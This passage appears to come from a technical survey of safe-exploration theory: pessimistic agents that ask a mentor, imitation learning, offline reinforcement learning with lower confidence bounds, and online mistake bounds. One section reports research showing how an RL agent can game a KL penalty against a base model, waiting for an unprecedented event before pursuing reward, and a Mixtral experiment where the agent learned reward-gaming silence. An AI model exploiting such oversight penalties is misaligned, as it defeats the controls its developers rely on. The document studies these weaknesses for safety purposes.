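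In the original two-button world, any β of at least one half makes the agent consider both worlds. Each button leads to Hell in one of them, so Y is 0 and the agent always asks. This depends on the reward in Hell being exactly zero. The theory assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so suppose that Hell and the press itself each give a reward of 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.99, Y is then 0.01 for both buttons. The agent asks only about 25% of the time, and it ends up in Hell about 38% of the time. Both buttons look equally bad, so pessimism gives it no reason to prefer one, and it isn't pessimistic enough to refuse both. The agent also needs models in which the first press of either button gives zero reward from then on.

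### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter prove that a long enough list of models supplies what is missing. Let E be any event that hasn't happened yet, such as "the agent presses the left button". Their theorem bounds the probability that the agent is ever the first to make E happen, by an action of its own and not the mentor's:

P(the agent causes E first) ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E · w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and c_E is a constant that depends on E.

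The proof uses one extra model, μ_E, which behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. If the list contains μ_E, define c_E as its prior probability divided by that of μ. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so the agent can't observe anything that changes this ratio without causing E.

Suppose the current probability of μ_E is above 1 − β. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined probability below 1 − β, so it must keep μ_E. Every plan that starts by causing E therefore has a pessimistic value of zero. If another plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that plan. Otherwise, Y is 0 and the agent asks the mentor for help. In either case, the agent doesn't cause E by itself.

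The probability of μ_E could still fall too low if the probability of μ did. In the true environment, the inverse of μ's probability is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present one. Doob's inequality therefore implies that the chance of this inverse ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Protection fails only if μ's probability falls from w to (1 − β)/c_E or below. Setting c to the ratio of these two values, c_E·w/(1 − β), gives the theorem's bound.

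If w = 10⁻⁶ and c_E = 10⁻³, the bound is (1 − β)/10⁻⁹, so 99% safety requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. The agent then has to consider enough models to cover all but a hundred-billionth of its belief.

| Prior probability w of the truth | c_E | Largest 1 − β for 99% safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁸ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³³ |

Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor take every action at first can raise w a great deal before the agent takes over, as in the second and fourth rows. It can't raise c_E, because μ and μ_E agree about everything the mentor does short of E. If each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior, c_E = 10⁻³ corresponds to an event that a program can recognise with about 10 extra bits, far fewer than a real catastrophe would need, and 10⁻³⁰ to one that takes about 100.

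### What counts as a precedent

The designer doesn't have to define the catastrophe or even think of it. But the list must contain μ_E, and Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory. A program must therefore be able to check for E within those limits.

The agent's action must also determine whether E happens, because the theorem defines an event by a history and the action that follows. "The agent takes the icy road" is therefore a much more useful event than "the car has crashed". If a drive that usually goes well ends in a crash, the second event first counts as happening at the next action, whatever it is. Every plan then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent asks, and under the theorem, the event is attributed to the mentor. Protecting against crashes requires applying the theorem to an event like "the agent takes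 an action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of a crash", which is harder for a model to recognise.

The agent treats harmless novelties the same way as dangerous ones. Every action is unprecedented under some description, since no history repeats exactly. The agent can still act because complicated descriptions have a very small c_E, and it ignores models whose probability is too low. A higher β makes it respect more complicated precedents, including more pointless ones.

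Cohen and Hutter apply the theorem to the event "the agent does something the mentor would never do" and call the resulting corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero, provided the models can detect one. The corollary resembles Kosoy's safety check, but it needs neither a finite list nor repeated states.

### The coin-flip mentor

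Cohen and Hutter found an example in which even an extremely pessimistic agent remains distinguishable from its mentor. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. For any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices slightly favour heads. If the observer starts out thinking a fair coin and a slightly biased one are equally likely, the mentor alone would cause E with probability at most about 1%. With the agent, E is certain to happen eventually if the bias is small enough.

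This is consistent with the precedent theorem, but it shows how important the theorem's exception for the mentor's actions is. For β close enough to 1, the agent almost never makes the choice that tips the observer over. Since E happens anyway, the mentor must usually make that choice. The agent chooses heads often enough to bring the observer close to that point, and an ordinary toss by the mentor then causes E. Cohen and Hutter conclude from their theorem that a catastrophe the mentor won't cause will probably never happen. That is correct only if the mentor wouldn't cause it in any situation the agent might lead to, including ones the mentor would never have reached alone.

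In the example, the difference is an improvement, because heads is better. It also illustrates the main reason for preferring this agent to a program that imitates the mentor: the agent may do better than the mentor. For complex tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue this informally, suggesting that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, which a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit. But in the numerical example above, safety requires a β of 99.999999999%, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

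### What the mentor must be able to do

Other methods have a person watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. That person must recognise danger in somebody else's behaviour, which can be harder than avoiding it. Suppose a sequence of forty harmless-looking commands would wipe a database. An administrator would never type that sequence, because there are so many other sequences to type, but might not notice a program entering it one command at a time. Cohen and Hutter's approach needs a mentor who doesn't wander into such failures and an agent pessimistic enough to avoid them. In the paper on Mentee, Cohen and colleagues accept that a veto is better if the mentor can be trusted to recognise risky actions as they come up, since it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent.

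### Results in the limit

Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent does at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and its probability of asking goes to zero. This happens because all the models it keeps become accurate about the agent's actual behaviour. If the mentor's policy stayed noticeably better, the random draw in step 3 would keep showing this, and the agent would keep asking. It would then learn what the mentor's policy achieves, and even its worst-case estimate of that policy would approach the true value, so it would have to choose something at least as good.

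Neither statement bounds regret, because an agent that asks at each of its first billion steps and only then begins to learn could satisfy both. The agent may also ask infinitely many times. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, it would go to zero, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 63,000 times in the first billion. The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current situation, so it leaves out earlier damage.

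Cohen and Hutter write that they would have liked finite bounds, but that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. The only finite performance bounds they knew of for such environments were on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. The impossibility applies to an agent without help, compared with the optimal policy. An agent with a mentor might still have low regret relative to that mentor, but they don't try to prove such a bound.

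Both results also assume that the true environment and the true mentor policy are on the agent's lists. The first assumption is mild if the list contains all computable environments, but nobody could run the resulting agent. Even with a short list, the paper's planning method evaluates every possible history up to its horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, only two actions and two possible rewards give about 10²⁷⁶ histories. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only for very simple sets of models and hope it will inspire approximations.

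### Imitation without resets

An agent that only copies the mentor doesn't need to model the environment, which makes a finite bound easier to prove. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) applied the same pessimism to predicting a demonstrator, their term for the mentor. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts after each episode. Their theorem allows a single run without restarts and assumes only that the demonstrator's policy is on a countable list.

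The imitator keeps every policy whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all policies ranked no lower than itself. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose it keeps two policies. One goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4, and the other goes left with 0.3 and right with 0.7. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.3, goes right with 0.4, and asks with 0.3. With the two buttons, one policy always presses left and the other always presses right, so both minimums are zero and the imitator is certain to ask.

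If w is now the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy, that policy stays among those the imitator keeps, for the whole run, with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The bound on asking is

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the sum runs over all steps, and A is the number of actions. It limits the sum of the *cubed* probabilities. If θₜ were 1/√t, this sum would be only about 2.6, although the imitator would ask infinitely often.

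The bound limits the number of queries in T steps to T^(2/3) times the cube root of the right-hand side. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true policy stays among those the agent considers with a probability of 99%, and the right-hand side is 4.8 × 10¹⁵. In any run shorter than 4.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, the limit is therefore higher than the number of steps. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

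Their toy example suggests that the imitator does much better than this. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features at random, with fixed probabilities that differ by client. Each of the twelve probabilities is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible policies. A client leaves once the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in 20 runs. The theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, but the true sum can't exceed the expected number of queries. However, the example satisfies the assumptions exactly, and the travel agent's choices never depend on earlier events.

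Another theorem shows that if the environment treats an action the same way whoever chose it, an event, such as a disaster, that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. An action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero for the imitator too, as long as the true policy remains among those the imitator considers. Actions that are rare but possible can become more common. Suppose the demonstrator makes a certain slip 1% of the time, and a rival policy gives it a probability of 50%. The imitator makes the slip by itself with probability 0.01 and asks for help with probability 0.49, in which case the demonstrator makes the slip 1% of the time, so the total is about 1.5%. The general bound allows such effects to accumulate, and it is extremely weak. For 1,000 steps and the values of A, w and α above, it is below 1 only for events whose probability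 under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−7,300,000).

The list must contain the demonstrator's exact policy, which Cohen and colleagues consider infeasible in many real settings. They leave to future work the case where the list contains only a close approximation. The designer also has to choose α well below w without knowing w.

### Why a penalty for unusual behaviour can fail

Developers of language models commonly train a *base model* to predict human text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new policy's behaviour gives, on average, that the base model didn't produce it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty doesn't reliably stop an agent from doing what its mentor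 wouldn't do when the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitation of the mentor.

Suppose, for example, that the person would never press a certain button, but the imitation has too little data to rule out a press and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation presses the button 1% of the time and receives no penalty, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

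The main theorem uses almost the same construction as the proof about precedents. For each policy on the imitation's list, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. Its program is only slightly longer, and no data from before E can distinguish the two. If the extra code takes 100 bits, the imitation gives the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An agent can then wait for E and follow a nearly reward-maximizing policy from then on, for a total penalty of at most about 69 nats. Spread over a million steps, this is 0.00007 nats per step. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer but doesn't remove the opportunity. Unlike the pessimistic agent, which avoids E because one of its models predicts disaster afterwards, the penalised agent can exploit E because one of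 the imitation's models allows almost anything after it.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student in a chat, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token chat. It learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were then empty too, each earning a neutral reward of 0.5. Much of the agent's divergence came early, as it established the silence, and continuing the silence added little. Under the 20-nat limit, a larger share of the teacher's replies were empty in longer chats. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model's chats to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

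An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues think that teachers in real conversations stay silent far less often than that, so the base model must overestimate how often people show simple but very rare behaviour. The experiment supports this part of the argument, but only for one model and one rather artificial reward. It doesn't test whether the best way to earn reward is generally simple, as the theorem requires, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

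They propose to measure the penalty against the pessimistic imitator from 2021. The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, provided the person's true policy is among those it still considers. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. When no action fits within the limit, the agent asks for help.

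This is the strongest protection a KL limit can give, but it fully prevents only things the person would never do. If the person causes some disaster with a probability of one in a billion, the agent can still raise that probability to about 11% under a limit of 2 nats. The method is also untested, because nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every hypothesis that matters.

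## Pessimism with a fixed record of past choices, 2020–2025

Cohen and Hutter could not give finite performance bounds for their pessimistic agent, which has a live mentor and plans for the worst plausible world. Such bounds do exist for *offline reinforcement learning*, a more restricted setting in which the learner receives a record of someone else's actions and what followed, such as hospital files or logs of human driving. The learner must choose a policy from this record alone, without experimenting or asking for help.

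### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The record contains 10,000 tries of action A, with an average reward of 0.60, and two tries of action B, both with a reward of 1. A naive learner picks B because its average is higher. A pessimistic learner first works out, for each of the K actions,

lower bound of action i = average reward of action i − √(ln(K/δ) / (2nᵢ)),

where nᵢ is the number of tries. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, all K true means lie above their lower bounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the margins are 0.014 and 0.96.

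| Action | Tries | Average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The pessimist picks A. This rule, usually called LCB for "lower confidence bound", is UCB1 with the bonus turned into a penalty.

The naive rule is more error-prone when the record contains many rare actions, because it picks the action with the highest average, which may be high only by luck. If there are 20 rare actions instead of one, each tried twice and each giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one has a perfect average is 85%. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that a longer record doesn't solve this problem. For any record length from 500 up, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the record and the naive learner still has an expected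 loss of nearly 0.3.

The guarantee for LCB has a very short proof, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues regard as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021). Let b be the margin of the best action, and assume every average is within its margin of the true mean. The learner chooses the action with the highest lower bound, so the chosen action's lower bound is at least the best action's. The chosen action's true mean is at least its own lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most 2b below its true mean, because its average may be too low by b and the learner subtracts another b. The loss is therefore at most 2b.

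The same argument works with any other action in place of the best one. Compared with A, the learner in the example loses at most 0.027. If B is the best action, the limit is 1.92, which is no guarantee. For an optimistic learner, the corresponding limit is twice the margin of the action it *chooses*. This is acceptable for UCB1 because each pull of an action shrinks its margin, but a learner with a fixed record can't collect more data to shrink it.

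### Coverage

The bound depends on how often the best action appears in the record. Rashidinejad and colleagues express this as a coverage coefficient C*, which in a bandit is 1 divided by the best action's share of the record. If the record has N entries, and N is at least 8C*·ln(1/δ), the loss is at most

2 · √(C* · ln(2K/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With 10,000 entries, two actions and δ = 0.05, this is 0.06 if the best action makes up half of the record, 0.13 if it makes up a tenth, and 0.42 if it makes up a hundredth.

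In an MDP, the coefficient compares two distributions over pairs of a state s and an action a:

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a).

d*(s, a) is the discounted share of time the optimal policy spends taking a in s, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the record. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the record, C* is at least 20. If the record lacks a pair that the optimal policy uses, C* is infinite.

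Many earlier theorems needed a similar limit for *every* policy. In World L, where the left button leads to Heaven, this would require entries about pressing the right button and about Hell, so somebody would have had to enter Hell. A finite C* requires only entries about the left button and Heaven, so a record made by people who know which button to press satisfies it.

### Subtracting uncertainty at every step

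*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the lower-bound rule to MDPs with episodes of H steps. Its algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γ that is large where the record has little relevant data. It limits the result to between 0 and the largest total reward still obtainable, and chooses the action with the highest result. That result becomes the state's value in the calculation for the previous step.

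Suppose the second and last step is a choice at a junction between a road and a bridge. The road has an estimated reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.03. The bridge has an estimated reward of 0.90 but a penalty of 0.80, because hardly anyone in the record crossed it. The junction is therefore worth 0.57, the road's reward minus its penalty. If moving to the junction brings no reward itself and has a penalty of 0.02, the learner values that move at 0.55.

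The theorem requires penalties that are large enough to cover all estimation errors at once with probability at least 1 − ξ. With that probability,

loss ≤ 2 · Σ over steps of E[Γ along the optimal policy's path].

In the example, the loss is at most 0.10 if the road is the best choice. If the bridge is the best choice, the limit on the loss is 1.64, which is more than the total reward available.

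The bound depends only on the optimal policy's path because a large enough penalty keeps every estimate from being too high. The learner may underestimate actions off that path, but it won't choose one because of an overestimate. Gaps in the record therefore matter only where they make the learner underestimate the optimal policy.

Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. If N recorded episodes cover the optimal path well, the loss is of order d^(3/2)·H²/√N, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A table of S states and A actions is the special case d = SA. With 5 states, 2 actions and H = 10, it takes 10 million episodes for this expression to fall to 1, out of a possible reward of 10. They also prove that for every algorithm there is some linear MDP and record for which the expected loss is at least a constant fraction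 of the summed uncertainty along the optimal path. Their upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of order dH times a logarithm.

For discounted MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss of a similar algorithm by the order of √(S·C*/((1−γ)⁵N)), where N now counts recorded steps. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of

S/((1−γ)²N) + √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)).

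With S = 5, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, limiting the loss to 10 out of a possible 100 takes about a billion recorded steps by the upper bound and about 60,000 by the lower bound, before constants and logarithms. The constants make the upper bound even larger, because the penalty contains a factor of 2,000 under its square root and the algorithm splits the record into about 2,000 parts to simplify the proof. With a billion steps, the algorithm would treat any action recorded fewer than about 130 million times in a given state as worthless. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the splitting is unnecessary in practice.

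### What the bounds promise about traps

These theorems bound the expected reward the finished policy loses per episode. They don't bound regret during learning, because the learner takes no actions while it learns, and they exclude any losses by the people who made the record. If the policy loses 0.05 per episode, it loses 500 over 10,000 episodes, and regret grows linearly because the policy never changes.

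Pessimism also keeps the learner away from the unknown. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an untried action in a bandit an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so its lower bound is −1 and any well-tested action beats it. If nobody in the record pressed the right-hand button, the learner won't press it either, so it never learns whether the button leads to Hell or to Heaven. If it leads to Heaven, C* is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing relative to the optimal policy. The learner still does nearly as well as any policy that the record covers. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had aimed for the same kind of guarantee in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, seeking the approximately best policy within the states and actions that the record explores.

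This protection is weaker against rare dangers. If an action wrecks a robot once in 1,000 tries on average, a record of 1,000 tries has a 37% chance of containing no wreck. Even if the record contains one wreck, that wreck lowers the average only slightly, and the lower bound is on the average.

The record also must not leave out failures. Jin and colleagues allow the recorded actions to be chosen in any way, even adversarially, but require every recorded reward and next state to follow the probabilities of the real MDP. If some robots fell into a ravine and their logs were lost with them, the surviving logs show only successful crossings. The penalty then shrinks as these misleading entries accumulate.

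### Is pessimism the right rule?

Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as worst-case optimal up to certain factors. Xiao and colleagues replied that, in bandits, so are its rivals. They studied all rules that pick the action with the highest value of

average reward + α/√nᵢ.

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when α is positive, and naive when α = 0. For every α between −√(2 ln(K/δ)) and +√(2 ln(K/δ)), with δ suitably chosen, the expected loss is at most 12·√(ln(K/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of times the least-tried action was tried. No algorithm can guarantee an expected loss of smaller order than 1/√n_min, so all these rules are optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

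This is because the worst case includes bandits where the least-tried action is the best. For example, B could give two rewards in two tries whether its true reward probability is 0.3 or 0.9. If A's is 0.6, an optimist who picks B loses 0.3 in expected reward in the first case, and a pessimist who picks A loses the same amount in the second.

As Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) point out in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, this doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, who take the worst case only over bandits with a given C*, where the best action has at least a certain share of the record. Even there, pessimism isn't always the best choice. If the best action makes up more than half of the record, a learner can copy the most frequent action, and its loss falls exponentially with N. With a share of 80% and 100 entries, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.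 But this rule fails completely once the share can be below half, and no single setting of LCB's penalty is optimal in both cases. With two or more states that appear at random, however, LCB attains the best possible rate for every C*, up to logarithms, while copying the most frequent action can leave a loss of C* − 1 however long the record is.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best one on every individual bandit. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the result compares losses by their ratio, which can be large even when both losses are tiny. Their proof uses two mirrored bandits, much like the two-button worlds. Suppose the actions have means of 1 and 0, normally distributed noise with variance 1, and 100 tries each. A neutral rule picks the wrong action with probability 8 × 10⁻¹³. A rule that favours the first action unless the second is ahead by more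 than 0.2 errs with probability 10⁻¹⁷ if the first is better, and does correspondingly worse if the second is. When the first action is better, the neutral rule's loss is therefore about 70,000 times larger than the biased rule's, but failures of either rule are too rare to observe in practice. As the record gets longer, the ratio grows without limit while both losses shrink towards zero.

They then defend pessimism by another standard. They divide the loss in each bandit by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value once it is known which action is best. Under LCB this ratio is at most of order √(ln n), where n is the size of the record. Under the naive and optimistic rules, it grows faster on some records. The standard favours learners that do well when the best action is well documented, so it suits records made by competent people. Someone who believes the record consists mainly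 of bad choices has no reason to adopt it.

Another advantage of LCB is that it needs many tries of only one good action, whereas the optimistic rule needs many tries of every action worse than some good one. If five of ten actions, picked at random, have unlimited data and the others have one try each, LCB has the lower loss bound with probability at least 99.6%. This compares bounds, not actual losses, but in simulations by Xiao and colleagues, the share of bandits on which LCB did best also approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

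### From the record to live learning

A designer may want the learner to start from a record and then improve by acting. Sentenac and colleagues study this for bandits and measure regret against both the best action and the *logging policy*, which picks each action as often as it appears in the record. If the record is uneven, LCB does better over short runs because UCB, which is optimistic, uses them to try actions that nobody has tried. UCB does better over long runs because it eventually finds the best action.

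Their algorithm, OTO, switches between the two rules by keeping an exploration budget, an idea from conservative bandits. It sets a floor slightly below the best lower bound in the record. OTO makes the optimistic choice if the guaranteed rewards so far, plus what LCB would earn in the remaining steps, leave a surplus over the floor, and the pessimistic choice otherwise. The designer sets a parameter α, with larger values allowing more exploration. Let u be the record's average margin, (Σ√mᵢ/m)·√(2 ln(K/δ)), where mᵢ counts the entries for action i and m counts all entries. With high probability, and for a known horizon, regret against the logging policy after t steps is at most (1 + α)·u·t. Regret against the best action exceeds a UCB-type bound by at most 12K·ln(K/δ)/(αu).

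Sentenac and colleagues tested OTO on 20 actions, ten with 200 recorded tries each and ten with none. When every recorded action gave a reward of 0.5 and every unrecorded one gave 0.25, LCB did best. When one unrecorded action gave 0.75 instead, LCB still had lower regret than UCB over 200 steps, but UCB had much lower regret over 2,000. OTO's regret was either close to that of the better rule or between the two. With α = 0.2, as in the experiment, the theorem's upper bound on regret against the logging policy over 2,000 steps is about 1,020. This is more than the total reward of 1,000 that the logging policy collects, so the theorem explains little of these results at this size.

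They also simulated a company choosing among programs that predict clicks on advertisements, using data from the advertising firm Avazu. On the company's own logs, the program with the lowest error scored 0.566, against 0.666 for the program already in use. On an unbiased sample, its error was 0.640, while the existing program's was 0.394. The logs contained only advertisements that the existing program had selected, so they were a poor guide to performance on other advertisements. Choosing by error on the logs did worse than LCB, UCB and OTO in every test.

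OTO counts future pessimistic earnings in advance, so it explores at the beginning. This is sensible in a bandit, but in the two-button world, with a record that covers only the safe button, which gives 1/2 per step, it would press an unmarked button at the first step. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) introduces LinOtO, which has to build up its budget before using it. LinOtO therefore relies on the record in early rounds, but this would only postpone pressing the unmarked button. LinOtO's main advance is to handle many related actions, each described by d numbers, with regret that depends on d instead of the number of actions. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) finds that known guarantees for standard algorithms are no longer optimal when the record settles some of the unknown numbers but not others, and derives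 a tighter bound.

How much optimism is useful also depends on whether the live task resembles the record. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers selected an optimistic and a pessimistic policy before seeing the live task. They then trained both for another 100,000 steps in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where a policy can start again after a fall. The pessimistic policy could do better when the task stayed close to the record, while the optimistic one adapted better to new tasks.

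## Predicting a mentor when each answer costs a query, 1988–2026

A learner with a live mentor can ask what to do in a state that a fixed record leaves out. The mentor guarantees of 2024–2026 rest on an older theory about how many answers such a learner needs. In this theory, the learner collects no reward. At each step it sees a state, predicts what the mentor would do there, and then learns the mentor's choice. Its loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. An adversary picks the states and may choose them based on the learner's earlier predictions.

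If the mentor tossed a coin between two actions in every state, any learner would be wrong half the time. The theory therefore assumes a known *policy class*, a set of policies that the learner considers. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes, minus the number the best policy in the class would make on the same states. Under the realizability assumption, the mentor's own policy is in the class, so the best policy makes no mistakes and regret is the learner's number of mistakes. The assumption doesn't require the mentor's policy to be good.

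### A vote among the surviving policies

Suppose a class contains 1,000 policies for a car, including the mentor's, and each policy either brakes or drives on in every state. The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of the policies that have always agreed with the mentor and predicts whatever most of them would do. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) proves that it makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N policies. After each mistake, the algorithm removes the policies that were wrong, which are at least half the list. It never removes the mentor's policy, so it can't halve the list more than log₂ N times. With 1,000 policies, that is at most nine mistakes, however long the run.

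The algorithm requires that the mentor never deviate from a policy in the class, because a single deviation permanently removes the correct policy. Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, lowers a policy's weight after an error instead of removing the policy. All policies start with equal weight. The learner chooses each action with probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it. After seeing the answer, the learner multiplies the weight of every policy that was wrong by e^(−η) and rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

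One example has four policies, A to D, and η = 1, so the factor is 0.37. In the first state, A and B would brake, while C and D would drive on. In the second, only A would brake. The mentor brakes in both states.

| Policy | Weight at the start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

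The learner's chance of a mistake is 0.50 in the first state and 0.63 in the second. Halving would have eliminated all but A by now, while Hedge can still return to B if A starts to fail.

A bound on Hedge's mistakes follows from the total weight before rescaling. If the policies that are wrong at some step hold a share p of the weight, the learner errs with probability p, and the total shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.63p, which is at most e^(−0.63p). After the whole run, the total is therefore at most e^(−0.63M), where M is the learner's expected number of mistakes. The best policy alone, if it has made m mistakes, still has a weight of e^(−m)/N. Comparing the two gives

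M ≤ 1.58 · (m + ln N).

If one of 1,000 policies is perfect, Hedge makes at most 10.9 mistakes on average, close to halving's limit. If the best policy makes 500 mistakes, Hedge's limit rises to about 800. When the horizon is known, a smaller η removes the factor of 1.58, and regret is then at most √((T/2)·ln N), or 186 for 1,000 policies and 10,000 steps.

Older voting algorithms use the same exponential weights without randomising. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues found in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (1994) that these algorithms have a lower worst-case limit on mistakes when their weights are built from sums of binomial coefficients instead.

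### Mistake trees and Littlestone dimension

The number of policies in a class can greatly overstate how hard the class is to learn. Littlestone gives an example that amounts to 1,024 policies for 1,024 states, where each policy brakes in exactly one state and no two brake in the same one. The logarithmic bound, log₂ 1,024, allows ten mistakes, but the halving algorithm makes at most one. It predicts "drive on" while most remaining policies do, and once the mentor brakes, only one policy is left.

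To find the exact number, Littlestone uses a *mistake tree*. The top of the tree is a state on which some policies disagree. Its two branches separate the policies that would brake there from those that would drive on. Each branch has its own state that splits its policies again, and so on. If every path down the tree passes k such states and still ends with at least one policy, an adversary can force k mistakes on any deterministic learner. The adversary shows the learner the top state, declares the learner's prediction wrong, moves to the branch that fits this answer, and repeats. After k mistakes, some policy in the class still agrees with every answer given. A learner that randomizes its predictions can expect at least k/2 mistakes. Researchers now call the largest such k the *Littlestone dimension* of the class.

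Littlestone also describes a learner that never makes more than k mistakes. For each possible answer, it finds the depth of the deepest complete tree for the policies that would remain, and it predicts the answer with the deeper tree. If both answers had a tree of depth k, joining the two trees under the current state would give one of depth k + 1, which contradicts the choice of k. Every mistake therefore leaves the learner with a shallower tree.

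This learner can do better than halving. Suppose there are nine policies for eight states. Five of them each brake in only one state, a different one of states 1 to 5. The other four all brake in state 6, drive on in states 1 to 5, and cover the four possible combinations in states 7 and 8. In state 6, the halving algorithm follows the majority of five and predicts "drive on". If it is wrong, the adversary can force two more mistakes in states 7 and 8, for a total of three. Littlestone's optimal learner predicts "brake", because it could still make two mistakes if the mentor's policy is one of the four, but only one if that policy is one of the five. It makes at most two mistakes in total.

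### Why a simple threshold can be unlearnable

Suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how dangerous the road is, and the mentor brakes whenever that number exceeds some threshold. The class contains a policy for every threshold. The adversary first shows the state 0.5. If the learner predicts "brake", the adversary answers "drive on", which puts the threshold at 0.5 or above, and next shows 0.75. If the learner predicts "drive on", the adversary answers "brake" and next shows 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold but never empties it, so the game can continue forever. In a run of 10,000 steps, a deterministic learner is wrong at every step, although some threshold fits all the answers. The class therefore has infinite Littlestone dimension.

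Another common measure of a class's complexity is its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For any single state strictly between 0 and 1, one threshold policy brakes and another drives on. For any two states, no threshold policy brakes in the less dangerous one and drives on in the more dangerous one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, the lowest possible value for a class with more than one policy.

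In practice, a computer stores the danger level with limited precision. With 32 bits, there are only 2³² + 1 distinguishable thresholds and halving makes at most 32 mistakes, so the infinite dimension matters less for a single number than it first appears. The adversary's strategy also depends on placing each state with extreme precision next to the unknown threshold, which hardly happens on real roads.

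### Smooth inputs

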